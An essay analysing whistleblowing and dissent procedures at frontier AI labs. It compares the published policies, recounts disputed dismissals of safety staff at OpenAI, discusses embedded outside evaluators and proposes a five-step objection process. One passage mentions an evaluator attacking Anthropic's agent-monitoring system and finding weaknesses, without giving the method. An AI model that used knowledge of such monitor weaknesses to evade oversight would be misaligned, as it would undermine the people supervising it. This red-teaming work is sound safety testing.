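Anthropic has published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. AIWI (2025) pointed out that the reporting policy doesn't cover all illegal conduct or other misconduct. The version of the framework that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 let staff report anonymously to the officer in charge of it, or to the board if the report was about that officer. It also ruled out non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff from raising safety concerns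 in public. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page summarises a broader whistleblowing policy. The company told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that this policy was private, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

A policy that covers only breaches of the framework leaves out the hardest cases for a dissenter. If Anthropic follows its framework but a researcher thinks the framework is too weak, the researcher has no breach to report.

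Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists where employees and outside workers can take a concern and forbids retaliation against them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google gave the institute further details, including timeframes for investigations.

Meta and Microsoft also have public codes of conduct that offer anonymous reporting and forbid retaliation. Companies write such codes mainly to deal with bribery, harassment and false accounts, and US securities law requires listed companies to have a confidential channel for accounting complaints. Neither Meta nor Microsoft appears to have published a procedure for raising a technical objection to a model's release. xAI keeps its policy private. It said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025)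 that it does so because the policy applies only to xAI employees.

"Unknown" in the table means that the company has not published a rule or that its public summary leaves the point open.

| Channel | 1. Can stop the work | 2. Independent | 3. Written reasons | 4. Answer in time | 5. Protects the reporter | 6. Outside reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly; Compliance decides whether it reaches the board | Partly; a separate team, but it may consult people involved in the decision | No | No | Yes, on paper | Yes, to public bodies |
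| Anthropic | Partly, for breaches of its framework | Partly, for breaches of its framework | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, on paper | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, on paper | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, on paper | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, on paper | Unknown |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
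| SB 53's minimum | Partly; directors see reports quarterly | Partly; accused officers and directors need not see them | No; updates only | No | Yes, for covered employees | Yes, for covered employees |

OpenAI has two clear failures partly because it published its rules, and outsiders can't assess rules that a company keeps private. The other labs may have better procedures than their public documents suggest, and their own staff can presumably read them. But a researcher choosing between job offers can't compare them, and outside experts can't point out the gaps as AIWI did for OpenAI. AIWI and more than 35 other signatories have asked the labs to publish their procedures. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that one unnamed company answered with a cease-and-desist letter.

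### Two disputes over dismissals at OpenAI

This year's two best-known tests of the fifth item both took place at OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell whether the company retaliated in either case. In the first, in January, OpenAI dismissed the safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies.

OpenAI defines retaliation as adverse action taken "because" someone raised a concern in good faith or used their rights under the policy. The dispute is therefore entirely about the company's motive, which the company investigates itself. If the executive is right, the policy failed to protect her. Even if OpenAI is right, the timing discouraged her colleagues from raising concerns, because they can't see the evidence.

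Around 1 October, OpenAI fired three more people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside firm that examined it. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was told in person, with nothing in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting work, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

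CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or the break-in. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three alleged that these reasons were pretexts and that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken or working with outsiders. OpenAI denied this.

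Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, the two bodies to which Compliance can send a safety concern. They wrote that if someone could now be fired for behaviour that was normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". This is a fair complaint whoever is right about the facts. OpenAI's policy protects reports to an "outside authority", which it defines as a public body, and lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. METR is a private organisation, so a researcher who shares more with it than managers intended breaks the policy, even if the aim is to help METR find a danger that the company asked it to look for. OpenAI could fix this by putting in writing what staff may tell evaluators.

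One fear in the letter was that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not ended that work, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November.

### Evidence on whether staff use the channels

In arguing that AI companies should publish their whistleblowing policies, AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees "don't know, understand, or trust" their company's policy. That evidence probably overstates the problem, because people who trust their employer's channel have little reason to contact a group like AIWI. No lab appears to have published a survey of its own staff on the question, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general has surveyed that agency's staff for years.

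People generally report internally first. According to *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, three-quarters of recipients of whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had already raised the problem within their organisation. This doesn't mean internal channels usually fail, because employees whose company fixed the problem would have had no reason to go to the commission.

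The best evidence about what internal reporting achieves comes from outside AI. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than 1.2 million reports made by employees of American public companies through internal systems run by a single provider. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system, roughly the gap between an average company and one with noticeably more reports, was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements over three years.

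Some of this correlation may come from a third cause. A company with decent managers could receive more reports, because staff expect to be heard, and also do fewer things worth suing over. Most reports in an ordinary company also concern things like harassment or theft, where an investigator can find out what happened. An investigation may not be able to settle a disagreement over whether a model is safe enough.

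Stubben and Welch's study is still useful to a lab's directors. On its evidence, directors who hear that nobody used the safety channel for a quarter should ask whether staff know the channel exists and what happened to the last person who used it, rather than take the lack of reports as a good sign.

### Ethics boards, internal auditors and outside evaluators

If staff don't trust Compliance, they need somebody else to go to. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett et al., 2023) suggests that such a board could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Its members could include people who understand AI and don't work for the company, which would help with the first two items of the test. But a company that creates a board can also abolish it. In 2019 Google dissolved an outside advisory council on AI about a week after announcing it, after staff protested against one of its members.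 For reporting to an ethics board to be worth the risk to an employee, the board would need a guaranteed term and the right to see the evidence and delay a release.

Schuett has also argued that frontier AI developers need an internal audit function, and that it could take reports from whistleblowers. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company manages its risks properly. They normally report to the board's audit committee rather than to the executives whose work they examine, so they would be more independent than a compliance team that answers to management. An auditor can easily establish that a team skipped a required test, but would need a technical expert to judge whether a bad result matters, and would probably have to borrow one from the teams that ran the test.

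Outside evaluators have the technical knowledge. Most have tested models from a distance, but the labs have begun to let some work inside. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this exercise and recommends that such evaluators work inside labs continuously, see what a comparable employee sees, and talk to staff in interviews, meetings and messaging channels. Under this proposal, serious concerns that the company leaves unresolved would go to its board and, if nothing else worked, to a government body. The paper also notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

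An evaluator who is in the building every day would be easy to approach. The dissenter wouldn't need to carry documents out, and could just suggest which test results to ask for. But the terms of the first large pilot limit this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

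OpenAI has a reasonable motive for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or may repeat a rumour. But the rule also means that a warning no one has written down can stay inside the company. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to describe such limits an essential part of the arrangement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

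Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators would also take a risk by acting on a tip, because the proposed federal whistleblower law would probably not protect an outside firm's staff. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to cover anyone a lab has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Until it does, an outside evaluator is a good person to tell about a danger only if the evaluator can confirm it from the lab's records and is willing to lose the contract.

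### A procedure that would pass

None of the three contact points would meet all six requirements alone, mainly because none can hold a launch while somebody considers the objection. A lab could meet them with a procedure of five steps:

1. Anyone who works on a model, including contractors, can file a short objection to a release, a training run or wider internal use. The form states the danger to life or property and the evidence. It goes into the file that decision-makers must read, and a copy goes straight to the board's safety committee. Filing it pauses the decision.
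2. Within two working days the committee's staff appoint three reviewers who took no part in the decision, one of them from a list that the objector supplies. The reviewers can end the pause at once if the form describes no danger to life or property.
3. Within five more working days the reviewers report, and the executive responsible for the decision gives a written answer with reasons.
4. If the objector is not satisfied, the board committee decides within three more working days. It can let the work go ahead, but a named director has to sign the reasons.
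5. The objector can file anonymously and may contact a public authority at any point. Evaluators working inside the lab can see every form and answer. For a year after someone files openly, the company can't dismiss them until the board committee has reviewed the grounds in writing.

The last step borrows from Gitau and colleagues' proposal that the law presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. With this step in place, someone other than OpenAI's executives would have seen the evidence before the dismissals, though that wouldn't have settled who was right in the disputes. Giving evaluators the forms would also reduce the problem with Apollo's terms, because an evaluator could cite a company document instead of a conversation.

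The evaluator with ten working days before launch would get a written answer by the seventh day and the committee's decision by the tenth, so the launch could still happen on time. An objection filed on the last working day before a launch would delay the launch by up to nine working days. If a lab made twelve major releases a year and four of them met such late objections, the delays would total at most 36 working days.

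If a lab received fifty objections a year and three people spent five days reviewing each, the reviews would take 750 working days, the work of three to four full-time researchers. At the pay reported for Anthropic's engineers, that would cost about $2 million a year. A delay could cost far more if a competitor launched first, which is the main reason a lab would hesitate to adopt the procedure alone. California could remove that disadvantage among the labs it regulates by adding deadlines and a short pause to SB 53's internal process.

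Some staff would abuse the pause, perhaps to hold up a product they disliked for other reasons. Step 2 should stop most of this within two days, since dislike of advertising in ChatGPT, for example, involves no danger to life. The company would also need an exception for urgent fixes, so that an objection couldn't delay a patch for a dangerous flaw. In a team of six, colleagues can often guess who filed an anonymous objection.

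The procedure would fit best into paperwork the labs are already creating. In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An objection could become part of that documentation, as a non-concurrence does at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

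Company lawyers may object most strongly to the written answers. If a model later hurt people, a signed statement that an executive had read the warning and gone ahead would be strong evidence against the company. California is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Executives would take more care over a decision they had to defend in writing, but their lawyers might advise them to answer as vaguely as possible. The directors could discourage this by reading a sample of the answers each quarter, when SB 53 already requires the company to send them its staff's reports.
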